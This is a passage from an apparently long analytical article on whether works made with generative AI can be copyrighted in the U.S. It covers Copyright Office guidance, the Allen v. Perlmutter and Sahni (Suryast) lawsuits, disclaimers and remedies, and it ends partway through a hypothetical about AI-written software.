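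Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* objects that it is unclear why a tool of this kind gives its user more control than other AI tools, or why the tool's choices are any less "expressive." Software that makes an actor look twenty years younger, for example, determines what happens to every wrinkle. The Office's distinction makes more sense if one considers what existed before anyone used the AI. Dupré had already sung the whole song and the actor had already played the scene, whereas a person who types a prompt has only described something.

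### Why prompts alone are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not make a user the author of what the system produces. Copyright may protect a long prompt as a piece of writing, but that protection covers the words of the prompt, not the picture generated from it.

The Office reasoned from disputes between people. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the software. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), the Third Circuit held that a man who had a printer combine a set of maps could be the author of the result, because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printer did not change the substance of his expression. In the Office's view, an image generator is much more like the programmers, who had a great deal left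 to decide, than the printer, who had very little.

To illustrate this, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather. The prompt also included a string of photographic terms. The picture showed the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, coloring, pose and expression, which the prompt had not mentioned, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

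The second picture is weaker evidence than it looks. Some systems let users fix the "seed," the number that starts image generation, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same image every time. This makes the cat's pose repeatable, but the user still hasn't chosen it. The Office accepted that control matters rather than predictability, so its argument depends on the gaps between the prompt and the picture.

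The cat image is also not a very demanding test of that argument. The Office left the pose and breed out of its prompt, then pointed out that the system had supplied them. A harder test would have specified both and checked whether the system followed the prompt. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag had argued in their comments that people should count as authors if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. The system's failure to include the wood requested in the prompt is some evidence against their view, but it is only one omission by one system. The Office answered more generally that even a very detailed prompt does not control how the system turns it into a picture.

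Many users revise a prompt dozens or hundreds of times. A publishers' association compared them to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it matches the picture in their mind. The Authors Guild compared them to gamblers spinning a roulette wheel. The Office agreed with the Guild, writing that each new prompt is another roll of the dice and that copyright does not reward effort. The dice comparison is right for a system that starts afresh each time, because the user carries over only the wording of the last prompt, while a painter builds on the paint already on the canvas.

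A user also does not become the author by picking the best result. Daniel Gervais, another law professor, gave the example of someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery that fits the idea exactly, but who had no part in making it.

The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to "current generally available technology." It might decide differently if users gained so much control that the system's part became mechanical. It also thought that changes in technology could strengthen its conclusion, because some systems already rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it, which leaves the user with less control.

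The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January, comes from a lawsuit over a picture that took at least 624 prompts. The government's lawyers pointed out that nothing in the record showed that the first 623 prompts had any influence on how the system handled the last one. In a footnote, they set aside newer models, released in early 2025, that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. Their argument would not work against someone who asks one of these models to change only a character's hat, and then only the color of the sky. Comparing repeated prompts to rolling dice would not work well either. The lawyers did not explain how the Office would treat a picture made this way, and a week later the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court only that the Office's conclusion about prompts was based on "then-current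 technology."

### A drawing that is still visible in the output

The Copyright Office is more willing to register a work when the person gave the AI system something they had made themselves. In March 2023 it registered *Rose Enigma*, an image by the artist Kris Kashtanova. Kashtanova drew a masklike face with roses by hand, then gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt asking for a photorealistic young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The output had realistic lips, rosebuds and shadows, but it kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features, the arrangement of the stems and the shape of four leaves.

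The U.S. Copyright Office explained that Kashtanova was the author of any human expression still perceptible in the output. The registration excludes the rest, including the three-dimensional rendering and the lighting. Similarly, when someone creates a new version of an old work, their copyright covers only what they added. The same principle applies to text. If a novelist has a chatbot change a story from the first person to the third, the novelist's plot details and phrasing will mostly remain.

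The reasoning is sound, because a drawing is already expression and not just an idea for a picture. But the resulting copyright can be hard to use. The registration covers Kashtanova's work only where it is unaltered and "separable from the non-human expression." Kashtanova's contribution includes the position of the nose but not its realistic appearance, and a court would have to separate the two before deciding whether someone had copied the protected part.

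The person's input must also remain visible in the work. The Copyright Office refused to register Ankit Sahni's *Suryast*, which an AI system made by applying the style of a van Gogh painting to Sahni's photograph, partly because the photograph was not clearly visible in the result.

### Selecting, arranging and editing

A person can also have copyright in how they choose and combine things they did not create. For example, an anthology of old poems can have copyright even though each poem is free for anyone to use. The Office applied this rule to AI in the case of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kashtanova.

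The Office first registered the comic without knowing that Kashtanova had made the images with the image generator Midjourney. When it found out, it began proceedings to cancel the registration. Kashtanova said the images had taken "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts," but in February 2023 the Office decided that Kashtanova was not the author of the individual images. It issued a new registration that covers the text, and the selection and arrangement of the images and text. It also accepted that edits to individual images could count as Kashtanova's authorship.

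The Copyright Office generally refuses to register a compilation of only two or three elements, because choosing so few involves too little creativity. An AI-generated picture with a one-line caption would probably be refused registration as a compilation, although a person who wrote a longer text to accompany the picture might have copyright in that text.

In early 2025 the Copyright Office registered "A Single Piece of American Cheese," an image that Kent Keirsey assembled from AI-generated elements, for his selection and arrangement of them. The registration shows that an image can be registered even if a machine generated all of its parts, but it does not give Keirsey a copyright in each part. Keirsey talked about registering work made with generative AI in the Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026).

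A person who edits an AI-generated picture can get copyright in the changes if they are creative enough. The U.S. Copyright Office extended this to edits made with AI. In an example it took from Midjourney's website, a user generates a print of a meadow trail, draws around part of it and enters a new prompt to put a stream there. The Office wrote that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control the "selection and placement of individual creative elements."

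The Office's position on editing is the least stable part of its report, because the user in the example chooses where the stream goes but still types a prompt to have the system draw it. In ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), Edward Lee welcomed the position but disagreed that editing could be separated from repeated prompting. He has a point, because if a person may direct a picture one region at a time, it is not obvious why someone who directs it one instruction at a time, with a model that changes nothing else, should get nothing. The Office's best answer is that both people might have copyright in the arrangement, but neither would have it in the stream.

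### How many works the Office has registered

By January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office had registered "hundreds of works that incorporate AI-generated material," according to its report. In the court filing of January 2026, the Office said it had made "thousands" of registrations for works created using AI. The two counts may measure slightly different things, since a person can create a work using AI without leaving any AI-generated material in it. The lawyers cited only the earlier report, with its figure of hundreds, as the source for "thousands." A week later, the government told the Supreme Court that the number had grown since January 2025 but gave no new figure.

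Even thousands would be a small share, because the Office examines about half a million applications a year. The figures show that using AI does not disqualify a work. But they give little information about how much of each work the Office protected, because a registration for a comic's text and layout counts the same as one for nearly every line of a drawing. They also leave out works whose makers did not tell the Office they had used AI.

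### An application for a picture book

Suppose Maria writes a story, generates pictures for it by typing prompts into an AI system, and arranges the pictures and text into a book. She wants to register the copyright.

The Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material if it is more than *de minimis*, or trivial. It has not set a percentage, but her sixteen full-page pictures are well over any likely limit. If she had only used a chatbot to suggest names for the dog, she would have nothing to disclose.

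She names herself as the author and claims the text and the selection and arrangement of the text and pictures. She enters a disclaimer such as "AI-generated images" in the space for material she is not claiming. The U.S. Copyright Office asks only for a brief statement, so she does not have to list her tools or work out how much of the book each one produced. An examiner can write to her to ask how she made the pictures. The application will cost more from 5 January 2027, when higher fees take effect, according to the Authors Guild's *Copyright Office Increases Fees in 2027* (2026).

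If the Office accepts her claim, the result is roughly this:

| Part of the book | On her application | Does the certificate cover it? | May others copy it without asking her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words of the story | Claimed | Yes | No, apart from fair use |
| A picture made only from prompts | Disclaimed | No | Yes |
| Her choice and placement of words and pictures | Claimed | Yes | No, apart from fair use |
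| Her own creative repainting of a picture | Claimed, if she did any | Yes, but only her changes | They may copy the AI-generated part, but not her changes |

A shop could therefore print one of the unedited pictures on a mug, but a rival publisher could not reprint the book page by page. The outcome is less certain if the rival took all sixteen pictures, kept them in order and wrote a new story around them. Maria could argue that the rival had copied her selection. But in *Zarya of the Dawn* the Office protected the way the images and text worked together, and it is unclear how much of that remains without the text.

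The Office usually accepts what applicants tell it, so Maria might be able to register her work without the disclaimer. But the Office could later move to cancel the registration, as it did with Kashtanova's first one, or she could lose it in a lawsuit. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated the registration of a claimant who had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material. That case did not involve AI, but a defendant could make the same argument about undisclosed AI-generated pictures.

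The Office's lawyers traced the disclaimer to application forms the Office used as early as 1909, which asked what was new in a later version of a book. Someone who publishes an old novel with a new introduction must still disclaim the novel. The Office's authority comes from section 409 of the Copyright Act, which lets the Register ask for information bearing on the "existence, ownership, or duration of the copyright." Courts presume that the facts on a certificate are true, so the Office wants the certificate to show what the author contributed.

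These are good reasons for requiring disclaimers, but the Office says both that a disclaimer is a light burden, because a few words are enough, and that it gives the public a clear record to rely on. Those two claims are hard to reconcile. If Maria repainted four of her sixteen pictures, the shop could not tell which four from a certificate that excludes "AI-generated images" and includes "edits." The comparison with an old novel is also imperfect, because the novel's editor knows where the introduction ends, while a writer who has passed a chapter back and forth with a chatbot may no longer know who wrote which sentence.

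### Complaints about the test

Critics have called the Office's approach both too rigid and too vague, and there is some truth in each complaint.

The charge that the Copyright Office is rigid mostly concerns prompts. The Office wrote in its report that "few bright-line rules are possible," but Privacy World's *Copyrighting AI-Generated Works Requires Sufficient Human Control Over the Expressive Elements* (2025) describes the Office's position on prompts as a "bright-line rule." The Office's own announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), says that visible human work and creative changes can bring an output within copyright, "but not the mere provision of prompts." The Office defends this as a finding about how today's systems work, which it will revisit as they change. But an examiner who applies the same finding to every system is still using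 a rule.

Bishop argued more broadly in her brief to the Supreme Court that the Copyright Act requires only originality and fixation, not any particular degree of control. In her view, an artist may choose an unpredictable medium, and the Office has no authority to punish that choice. She also accused the Office of declaring AI output "categorically ineligible." That accusation goes too far, because the Office has registered *Rose Enigma* and many other works that contain such output.

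The Office answers that copyright covers only what is original to the author. Asking who controlled the expression helps determine whose expression it is. This reading of the law is better than Bishop allows. Her example of a sufficient prompt, "image of a leather tome," may be slightly creative, but a customer who said those words to a painter would not be the author of the painting.

Her argument was stronger when she cited cases about software. In *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982), the Second Circuit protected a video game's display even though a computer program generated it, which shows that a computer can produce the final image without defeating copyright. But a game's designers decide what will appear on the screen, whereas most people who use an image generator did not design it. The D.C. Circuit also twice overturned the Office's refusal to register the game *Breakout*, and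 the second time it warned the Register not to "ratchet" the threshold up beyond a minimal creative spark. A judge who thought the control test raised the threshold that way could use the case against the Office.

Both companies and artists complained about vagueness. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub told the Office that works made with AI tools are less commercially viable when their copyright protection is uncertain. Several commenters wanted Congress to write standards into the law. Abbott, for example, proposed a presumption that the owner of an AI system is the author of its output.

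The U.S. Copyright Office replied that a statute could not draw much clearer lines, because whether a person contributed enough depends on the work and how it was made. That is probably true, since Congress could hardly specify how many changes to a picture are enough. But the Office could have given more examples and said how it would decide them. It reproduced Midjourney's pictures of the meadow and the stream but did not say whether the finished print would qualify for copyright. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits the Office's report with some useful clarity but finds that parts of it "fail to adequately address the complexity of AI-generated works." The Office expects judges to supply more detail, partly by reviewing its refusals to register works.

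## The lawsuits over whether prompting is authorship

The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that Thaler's case did not raise the question of how much a person must contribute to be an author. That question was already before a federal judge in Colorado in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, in which the artist Jason Allen claims to be the author of a picture he made by writing prompts for Midjourney. The government answered him on 16 January 2026, a week before it filed its brief in *Thaler*. In May 2026, Ankit Sahni brought a second suit, over a picture that began as his own photograph.

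### Allen's picture and the Office's offer

In 2022 Allen set out to make a picture of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera in a grand theater. Each time he entered a prompt, Midjourney produced four images in about a minute. He looked at which of his words had affected the images, rewrote the prompt and tried again, at least 624 times. In *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) estimated that this took 114 hours, assuming about ten minutes of study per round. He then enlarged the image he liked best, used Photoshop to fix flaws and adjust details, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI. The result, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial," won a prize at the Colorado State Fair.

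Allen applied to register the picture on 21 September 2022. He named himself as the only author and did not mention AI, but the prize had made national news, and the examiner asked to see his prompts. He refused and described only the kinds of things they covered, such as the subject, tone, colors, composition and era. He told the Office that disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems far less impressive once people know how it works.

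The examiner thought Allen had added "new creative authorship" to the Midjourney image, and offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the rest. Allen declined, and the Office refused registration in December 2022 and again in June 2023. The Review Board issued the final refusal on 5 September 2023.

It is not entirely clear how firm the offer was. In its court filing, the U.S. Copyright Office wrote in one place that it "would have issued" a certificate, in another that Allen "likely could have" registered the work, and in a third that it had been willing to consider registering it. The Review Board told him only that he could file a new application and explain why his edits were creative enough. But according to Allen, the Office had already found that his Photoshop edits were creative enough, so he would very probably have received a certificate.

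That certificate would have been little use to Allen, because it would have covered only the retouching, not the singers or the theater. In the complaint, he pointed to an unauthorized copy for sale on Etsy and to an artist in Australia who had put the whole picture into a work of his own. The artist wrote on Facebook that this was not theft, because Allen had never had any rights in the picture.

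Allen sued in September 2024. The following April, his lawyer tried to leave the case because Allen had not paid all his bills, and Allen hired the lawyer who was representing Thaler, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In August 2025 Allen moved for summary judgment, repeating some of the arguments made for Thaler, including the complaint that the Office had turned a Register's "musings" from 1965 into law. Edward Lee, the law professor who had criticized the Office's treatment of editing, filed a brief supporting Allen. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) quotes Lee describing the Colorado court as the first federal court to review the Office's test for works made with prompts.

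### Ideas, effort and commissions

The government's lawyers began with the rule that copyright does not cover ideas. From Allen's description, they concluded that his prompts gave Midjourney a subject and a mood for the picture, and that this amounts to an idea. They also quoted his statement in a motion that he had "refined this idea over 600 times." The word "idea" proves little here, since artists often use it for a finished conception. It matters more that a prompt for "Renaissance" art leaves open almost everything a viewer will see.

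They then argued that the 624 prompts do not matter, because *Feist* rejected the theory that hard work earns a copyright. They also cited *Meshwerks v. Toyota*, a 2008 decision by the Tenth Circuit, whose precedents bind the Colorado judge. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote that in assessing originality "we look only at the final product, not the process."

Read literally, that sentence helps Allen. The final product is an elaborate picture, and the government accepts that the Office never found it too ordinary for copyright. But the government had to examine the process in detail to show that most of the picture is not Allen's. The two positions are consistent if a court looks at the picture to decide whether it is original, and at how it was made to decide who contributed that originality. In that case, the 624 prompts are relevant as evidence of what Allen decided, even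 though the labor of writing them doesn't count toward authorship.

The most important part of the legal argument is a comparison with commissioned art. A collector who gives a painter general directions, looks at several attempts and accepts one does not become the author of the painting. Besides *S.O.S. v. Payday*, the dispute over a company's software, the U.S. Copyright Office relied on *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, a 1990 Eleventh Circuit decision. A home builder had given an outside firm a small sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the plans the firm drew. The court held that he was not an author of the drawings.

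In each of these cases somebody else had done the drawing or the programming, so the judges were choosing between two people. The government did not discuss how this differs from Allen's case, where nobody is the author of the Midjourney image if he isn't. A court might therefore treat him like a photographer, who gets credit for what the camera does because no one else has a claim to it. This argument helps Allen only a little, because copyright law does not require every picture to have an author, and the courts have left Thaler's without one. The court in *S.O.S.* also reasoned that describing what you want isn't authorship, and that reasoning does not depend on who carries out the description.

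*M.G.B. Homes* is a slightly awkward case for the Office to cite. A sketch was not enough for authorship there, yet the Office registered Kris Kashtanova's *Rose Enigma* because Kashtanova's hand drawing was still visible in the output. The difference is probably that Kashtanova's registration covers only the drawing where it shows through, whereas the builder claimed to be an author of the finished plans. Allen supplied no drawing, so under that distinction he has nothing to claim in the Midjourney image.

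Allen preferred to compare himself to a film director who keeps asking a cameraman for another take. He wrote that the record for takes of a single scene with dialogue is 148. He added that a director would replace a cameraman who kept getting it wrong, but a director in that position is not in control of the shot. In the same complaint, Allen wrote both that Midjourney "simply executed" his detailed guidance and that it sometimes ignored parts of his instructions. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second supports the government.

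### Bunnies, owls and a party with no cake

Whether Allen controlled the picture depends partly on how Midjourney works, and on this point the government cited the company's own instructions to users. Midjourney told them to concentrate on the main concepts, use short, simple sentences and avoid long lists. It warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, and that "anything you leave out will be randomized."

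The file also contained prompts next to the images that came from them. Some were from Midjourney's instructions and others from the Office's correspondence about *Zarya of the Dawn*:

| What the user asked for | What Midjourney produced |
|---|---|
| "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy" | Four different bunnies, several with high ears, one missing an ear and at least one that looks unhappy |
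| "celadon owl pitcher" | Twelve green ceramic owls with different shapes, shades and eyes |
| A holographic, elderly, curly-haired woman named Raya inside a Star Trek spaceship | A woman who does not look elderly, in a generic science-fiction setting |

The owls are the least persuasive of these examples. A three-word prompt leaves nearly everything open, so it is unsurprising that the twelve results differ. A human potter given the same three words would also have had to invent the rest. The bunnies are better evidence, because the user specified the ears and the mood and Midjourney did not reliably supply either. Raya is similar. Together, the examples show two separate problems. The system filled in what the user left out, and it sometimes failed to do what the user asked.

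None of this evidence concerns Allen's picture. He spent many hours learning how the system responded, and may have had more control than whoever asked for a happy bunny. As proof of the skill users develop, he said in the complaint that Midjourney treats a prompt for a cat on a sunny windowsill very differently if the windowsill comes first. But both prompts describe the same scene, so if changing the word order changes the picture, some of the difference comes from the system and not from anything the user wanted to express. An experienced user could learn to exploit the effect, much as a watercolorist learns how wet paper behaves, but no one can judge whether Allen did without seeing his prompts.

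Allen's refusal to disclose his prompts badly weakens his case, because the agency file that the judge will review doesn't contain them. The government could point out that Allen never claimed to have specified how many people would appear, what color each dress would be or where the light would fall. The case is still a much better test than Thaler's, because Allen claimed from the start to be the author. But it has the same gap in its record, and a judge who rules on it will have to decide how much 624 prompts contributed without seeing them.

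The government overstated the limits on Allen when it wrote that at each stage he could only accept an entire image or reject it and try again. Its own account of the facts includes a third option, Midjourney's "variations" feature, which produces four new images similar in style and composition to one the user has picked. Allen used that feature before settling on the final image. It is not quite the same as starting over, because the user can keep a composition and change the rest, but the user still cannot decide which details will change.

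### Chance, selection and photographs

Allen's main reply, in a passage quoted in *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, is that courts have never refused a photographer copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over the result. He added that chance has long played a part in art protected by copyright. He could have cited Judge Learned Hand's statement in a 1921 opinion, quoted in *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that "no photograph, however simple, can be unaffected by the personal influence of the author."

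But personal influence cannot be the whole test, because the collector influences the painting too. The photographer is different because nobody and nothing else composes the picture. A camera records whatever is in front of it from wherever the photographer stands. Even if a bird flies into the frame unexpectedly, its position in the picture results from when and where the photographer took the shot. According to the Office, Midjourney starts each image with random visual noise and turns that noise into a scene.

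The government also denied that photographers own everything in their pictures. It cited *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, which Allen had used to argue that a lucky photograph can be copyrighted. The case concerned a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a church. The First Circuit held that the photographer's copyright did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church. Similarly, the government argued that a person who uses Midjourney should not own what the system supplied.

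This is right about the scope of protection, but it does not explain why the Office lets a photographer register such a picture without disclaiming the church, yet requires Allen to disclaim the Midjourney material. According to the filing, applicants need not disclaim material that is trivial or obvious, and the Midjourney material in Allen's picture was neither. People looking at a photograph know that the photographer did not build the church, but they cannot tell which parts of Allen's picture came from Midjourney. That is a sensible reason for requiring a disclaimer, but it concerns what the public needs to know and does not bear on whether Allen is the author.

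Allen then argued that an artist can adopt an accident. Like Abbott, he relied on the passage about a clap of thunder in *Alfred Bell*, a case about engravings of old paintings. The government replied that a later court had called this passage dictum, a remark that the judges did not need in order to decide the case. It also argued that an engraver whose hand slips has still made the line, so the passage shows that people can own their own accidents, but not that they can adopt something another person or a machine has made.

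The government's reading fits the facts of *Alfred Bell* better, since everything new in the engravings came from the engravers. Allen had also weakened his position by conceding, in a footnote, that choosing one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. He presumably thought that his picture was different because he had asked for it, but that distinction relies on his earlier argument that his prompts were enough to make him the author.

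Some of his other replies miss the point. As quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he argued that nobody could call the picture "garden variety" when it had won a state art competition. The Office's objection was that most of the picture was not his, not that it was dull. He also argued that the refusal denied him a constitutional right, but, as the government answered, the Constitution itself grants no copyrights.

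### How Allen could lose without an answer

The judge may never decide whether prompting can make someone an author. According to the government, Allen mentioned the disclaimer requirement only once in his motion, and he claimed that "at least some" of the work reflected his creative decisions. The Office has never disputed that some of it did. If more than a trivial part of the rest came from Midjourney, the Office was entitled to ask for a disclaimer. The judge could uphold the refusal for that reason alone and leave open whether someone who wrote better prompts, or kept a record of them, would be the author of much more.

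The standard of review could also limit what the ruling settles. Allen cited *Loper Bright* for the rule that judges must decide legal questions for themselves. The government accepted that rule for the meaning of the Copyright Act, but argued that courts should defer to the agency when it applies a settled standard to the facts. Whether an author must control the expression is a question of law, but how much control Midjourney gave its users in 2022 is mostly a question of fact. On the factual question, the judge would ask only whether the Office had substantial evidence. Midjourney's own instructions probably provide it, even if another official might have read them differently.

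### What better control would change

In the filing's seventh footnote, the lawyers set aside newer models that edit an existing image on plain-English instructions. The footnote reveals a difficulty, because the government's two arguments against Allen lead to the same conclusion only when the software is hard to control.

The first argument, about control, is that Midjourney did not do what users asked, so users did not determine the result. The second, about commissioning, is that a person who tells somebody else what to make is not the author. If Allen remade his picture with a newer model, he could have it move one singer a step to the left, turn her dress green and dim the lamps behind her, with each edit starting from the last version. After fifty such edits, the evidence about bunnies and cake would be irrelevant. The commissioning argument would be as strong as before, because a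 collector doesn't become the painter by having a painter repaint a canvas fifty times.

The government would then have to choose between relying on control and relying on the commissioning cases. If it relied on control, it would have to accept some users of these models as authors. The commissioning cases would make it hard to explain why the Copyright Office has said its conclusion about prompts depends on the state of the technology.

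*Andrien*, the case about the printed maps, suggests a test, because the Third Circuit required the printer's part to be "rote or mechanical transcription." For a newer model, the test would turn on how much the model still has to supply after each instruction. If a user tells it to make the dress green, it still picks the shade, the folds and the way the light falls on the cloth. A more capable model makes these choices more convincingly, so better software does not automatically make its user more of an author. The user has a stronger claim to authorship when the software lets them specify and correct more of the picture.

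A court following *Andrien* might find that Allen authored the arrangement he dictated but not the brushwork. The same reasoning would give users of newer models more protection than the Office now gives people who only write prompts, but less than Allen wants. Allen made his 2022 picture with the second version of Midjourney, according to the complaint, so a ruling on it would not decide the question for users of newer models.

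### Sahni's photograph

Sahni's case does not involve text prompts. He photographed a sunset over a building, then loaded the photograph into an AI painting app called RAGHAV, along with a copy of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a number that set how strongly to apply the painting's style. He applied to register the result, "Suryast," on 1 December 2021. The form listed him and RAGHAV as authors and gave RAGHAV's year of birth as 2020.

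The Office refused three times, for different reasons. In June 2022 an examiner wrote that the human authorship could not be separated from what the program had made. In April 2023 the Office treated the picture as a derivative work, a new version of an existing one, and found that no human had made the new parts. The Review Board issued the final refusal in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023). It held that Sahni had supplied only three inputs, that choosing a single number was too trivial to count, and that a version of his photograph in the style of *The Starry Night* was just an idea.

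Sahni's company, Suryast U.S. Enterprises, sued in the federal court for the Central District of California on 8 May 2026. The complaint, quoted in PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026), says the photograph determined that the work would have "buildings, a sunset, a large portion of the sky," and where each would be.

Sahni has a stronger starting point than Allen, because a photograph is already expression and nobody disputes that Sahni took it. The Board's weakest claim is that he did not control the placement of the sunset, clouds and building. A few lines earlier, it had quoted his explanation that RAGHAV produces an image with the same content as the original photograph. If that is how the app works, the layout came largely from his photograph. The comparison with *Rose Enigma* also helps him, because the Office had registered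 that image nine months earlier on the ground that a person's own drawing remained visible in it.

The Board replied that the photograph is a separate work, which Sahni can register, and that copyright in a new version covers only what is new. This is the ordinary rule for derivative works, and it limits what he loses. But Kashtanova's drawing also existed before the AI system changed it, and the Office registered that image to the extent that the artist's work showed through. Sahni can fairly ask why the Office refused his image entirely. The Office later said that his photograph was not clearly visible in the result, and a judge can check that by looking at the image.

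IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) suggests that Sahni may have better facts than Allen, partly because Sahni supplied the photograph and chose the style, so it is unclear what the Office would want him to disclaim. This goes too far, because the style was van Gogh's and copyright does not cover style anyway. The obvious things to disclaim are the brush strokes and colors. The Board quoted Sahni as having said elsewhere that RAGHAV "chooses and creates" both.

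His own statements are the main threat to his case. He first told the Office that he had listed RAGHAV as an author because its contribution was "distinct, disparate and independent" from his. A year later he described it as a tool that, like Photoshop, mechanically applied colors and shapes as he directed. In 2023, to escape the rule on derivative works, he argued that "Suryast" was not "substantially similar" to his photograph, but he now needs the court to see the photograph in it. The file that the judge reviews will include his letters making these statements, much as Abbott's letters to the Office remained in the record throughout Thaler's case.

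The California court is in the Ninth Circuit, so it also has different precedents to follow. One is *S.O.S. v. Payday*, but that case involved someone who only described what she wanted, so it is less of an obstacle to a man who supplied a photograph. In *Urantia*, the same circuit found that the people who had arranged the celestial beings' answers had done enough for copyright. That case suggests a middle course, since the protection came from the human contribution alone.

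### What a win would bring

The two sides in the Colorado case finished their written arguments in early 2026, and Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) still listed it as pending on 28 May. No ruling in either case appears to have been published by early December.

Neither Allen nor Sahni is likely to get a registration from the court, even if he wins. In his complaint, Allen asked the court to order the Office to register the picture. The government replied that a court reviewing an agency's decision under the APA can set it aside but should then return the application to the agency for a new decision. It cited *Nova Stylings v. Ladd*, in which the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1983 that a trial court could not compel the Office to register a work. That decision binds the judge in Sahni's case. In 1992, the D.C. Circuit likewise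 returned the *Breakout* application to the Register for "renewed consideration."

The effect of such a win would depend on the court's reasons. If the judge finds only that the Office explained itself badly, or applied a fixed rule where it had promised to look at each case, the Office could refuse again with a better explanation. IP & Media Law Updates expects that even this narrow ruling could help artists by forcing the Office to look at what each person did. If the judge holds that detailed prompting can be authorship under the Act, the Office would have to apply that holding to Allen, and would presumably start by asking for his prompts again.

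Allen could also get a direct answer by suing an infringer, such as the seller on Etsy, despite the refusal. He could then offer new evidence of how he made the picture. But he has already had trouble paying for one lawsuit, and in a new one the seller's lawyers could demand to see the prompts.

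## What the lack of copyright means for people who use AI

If part of a work has no legal author, nobody owns a copyright in that part. Anyone may copy, change or sell it without asking, and the person who generated it cannot stop them. Copyright still covers whatever a person contributed, such as the story in Maria's picture book.

Companies that sell software have more to lose. Many now use "vibe coding," in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* cites an October 2025 survey in which developers estimated that 42% of code was AI-generated or AI-assisted. The figure is probably higher now.

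Copying AI-written code isn't always safe, because it can contain somebody else's protected work. In *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (Jahner 2026), the lawyer Airina Rodrigues warns that it may include recognizable pieces of open-source code, which others may use only on certain conditions. A company that copied a rival's AI-written program could therefore unknowingly infringe a third party's copyright.

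### What an owner can recover

If the Copyright Office refuses to register a work, the applicant can still sue for infringement but must notify the Register of Copyrights. The Register then has 60 days to join the suit, but only to argue whether the work qualifies for registration.

Under section 504, a copyright owner who wins can choose either their actual losses plus any of the infringer's profits that came from the infringement, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The court sets statutory damages between $750 and $30,000 for each work, regardless of how many copies were made. It can go up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or down to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing. The court may also order the losing side to pay the winner's reasonable attorney's fees, which can matter more than the damages when someone has copied a single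 picture.

Statutory damages and attorney's fees depend on registering early. Under section 412, the owner of a published work cannot get either for an infringement that began before the effective date of registration, unless the owner registered within three months of publication. The effective date is the day the Copyright Office has received an acceptable application, the fee and a copy of the work, so a slow examination does not delay it.

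This rule might also help an applicant whom the Office wrongly refused. Congress let either the Register or a court find the application acceptable later, and the House report in the U.S. Code explains that this allows for mistaken refusals. If Jason Allen wins, he could argue that his registration should date from 2022, before many of the copies he complains about.

### Misstating who made the work

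Under section 411(b), a registration certificate supports a lawsuit despite a mistake in the application, unless the applicant knew that the information was inaccurate and the Register would have refused registration because of it. The court has to ask the Register whether the mistake would have led to a refusal.

In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that this provision excuses honest mistakes about the law as well as the facts. The law firm Severson explains that Unicolors had registered 31 fabric designs as a group, knowing that it had already sold some of them. A court could invalidate the registration only if the company also knew that this made its application wrong.

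The decision could protect an illustrator who knows that an AI system drew a picture but sincerely believes they are its author because they wrote the prompt. It would be less help to a software company whose lawyers had circulated the Copyright Office's guidance.

Even a knowing misstatement in a registration application does not destroy the copyright in the human part of the work. Section 411(b) concerns only the ability to sue and the remedies available, so the owner could presumably apply again with an accurate disclaimer. But the new registration would have a later effective date, so the owner probably could not recover statutory damages or attorney's fees from anyone who had started copying before then.

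### A program by agents and engineers

Suppose a company called Tideline sells a downloadable program for managing boatyards. AI agents wrote 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, and Tideline's engineers wrote the other 20,000 by hand. Tideline publishes the program on 1 March and applies to register it on 20 April. It claims the engineers' code as a work made for hire and disclaims the rest as "source code generated by artificial intelligence." The Copyright Office accepts the claim. In June a former contractor gives the source code to a rival, which starts selling its own version.

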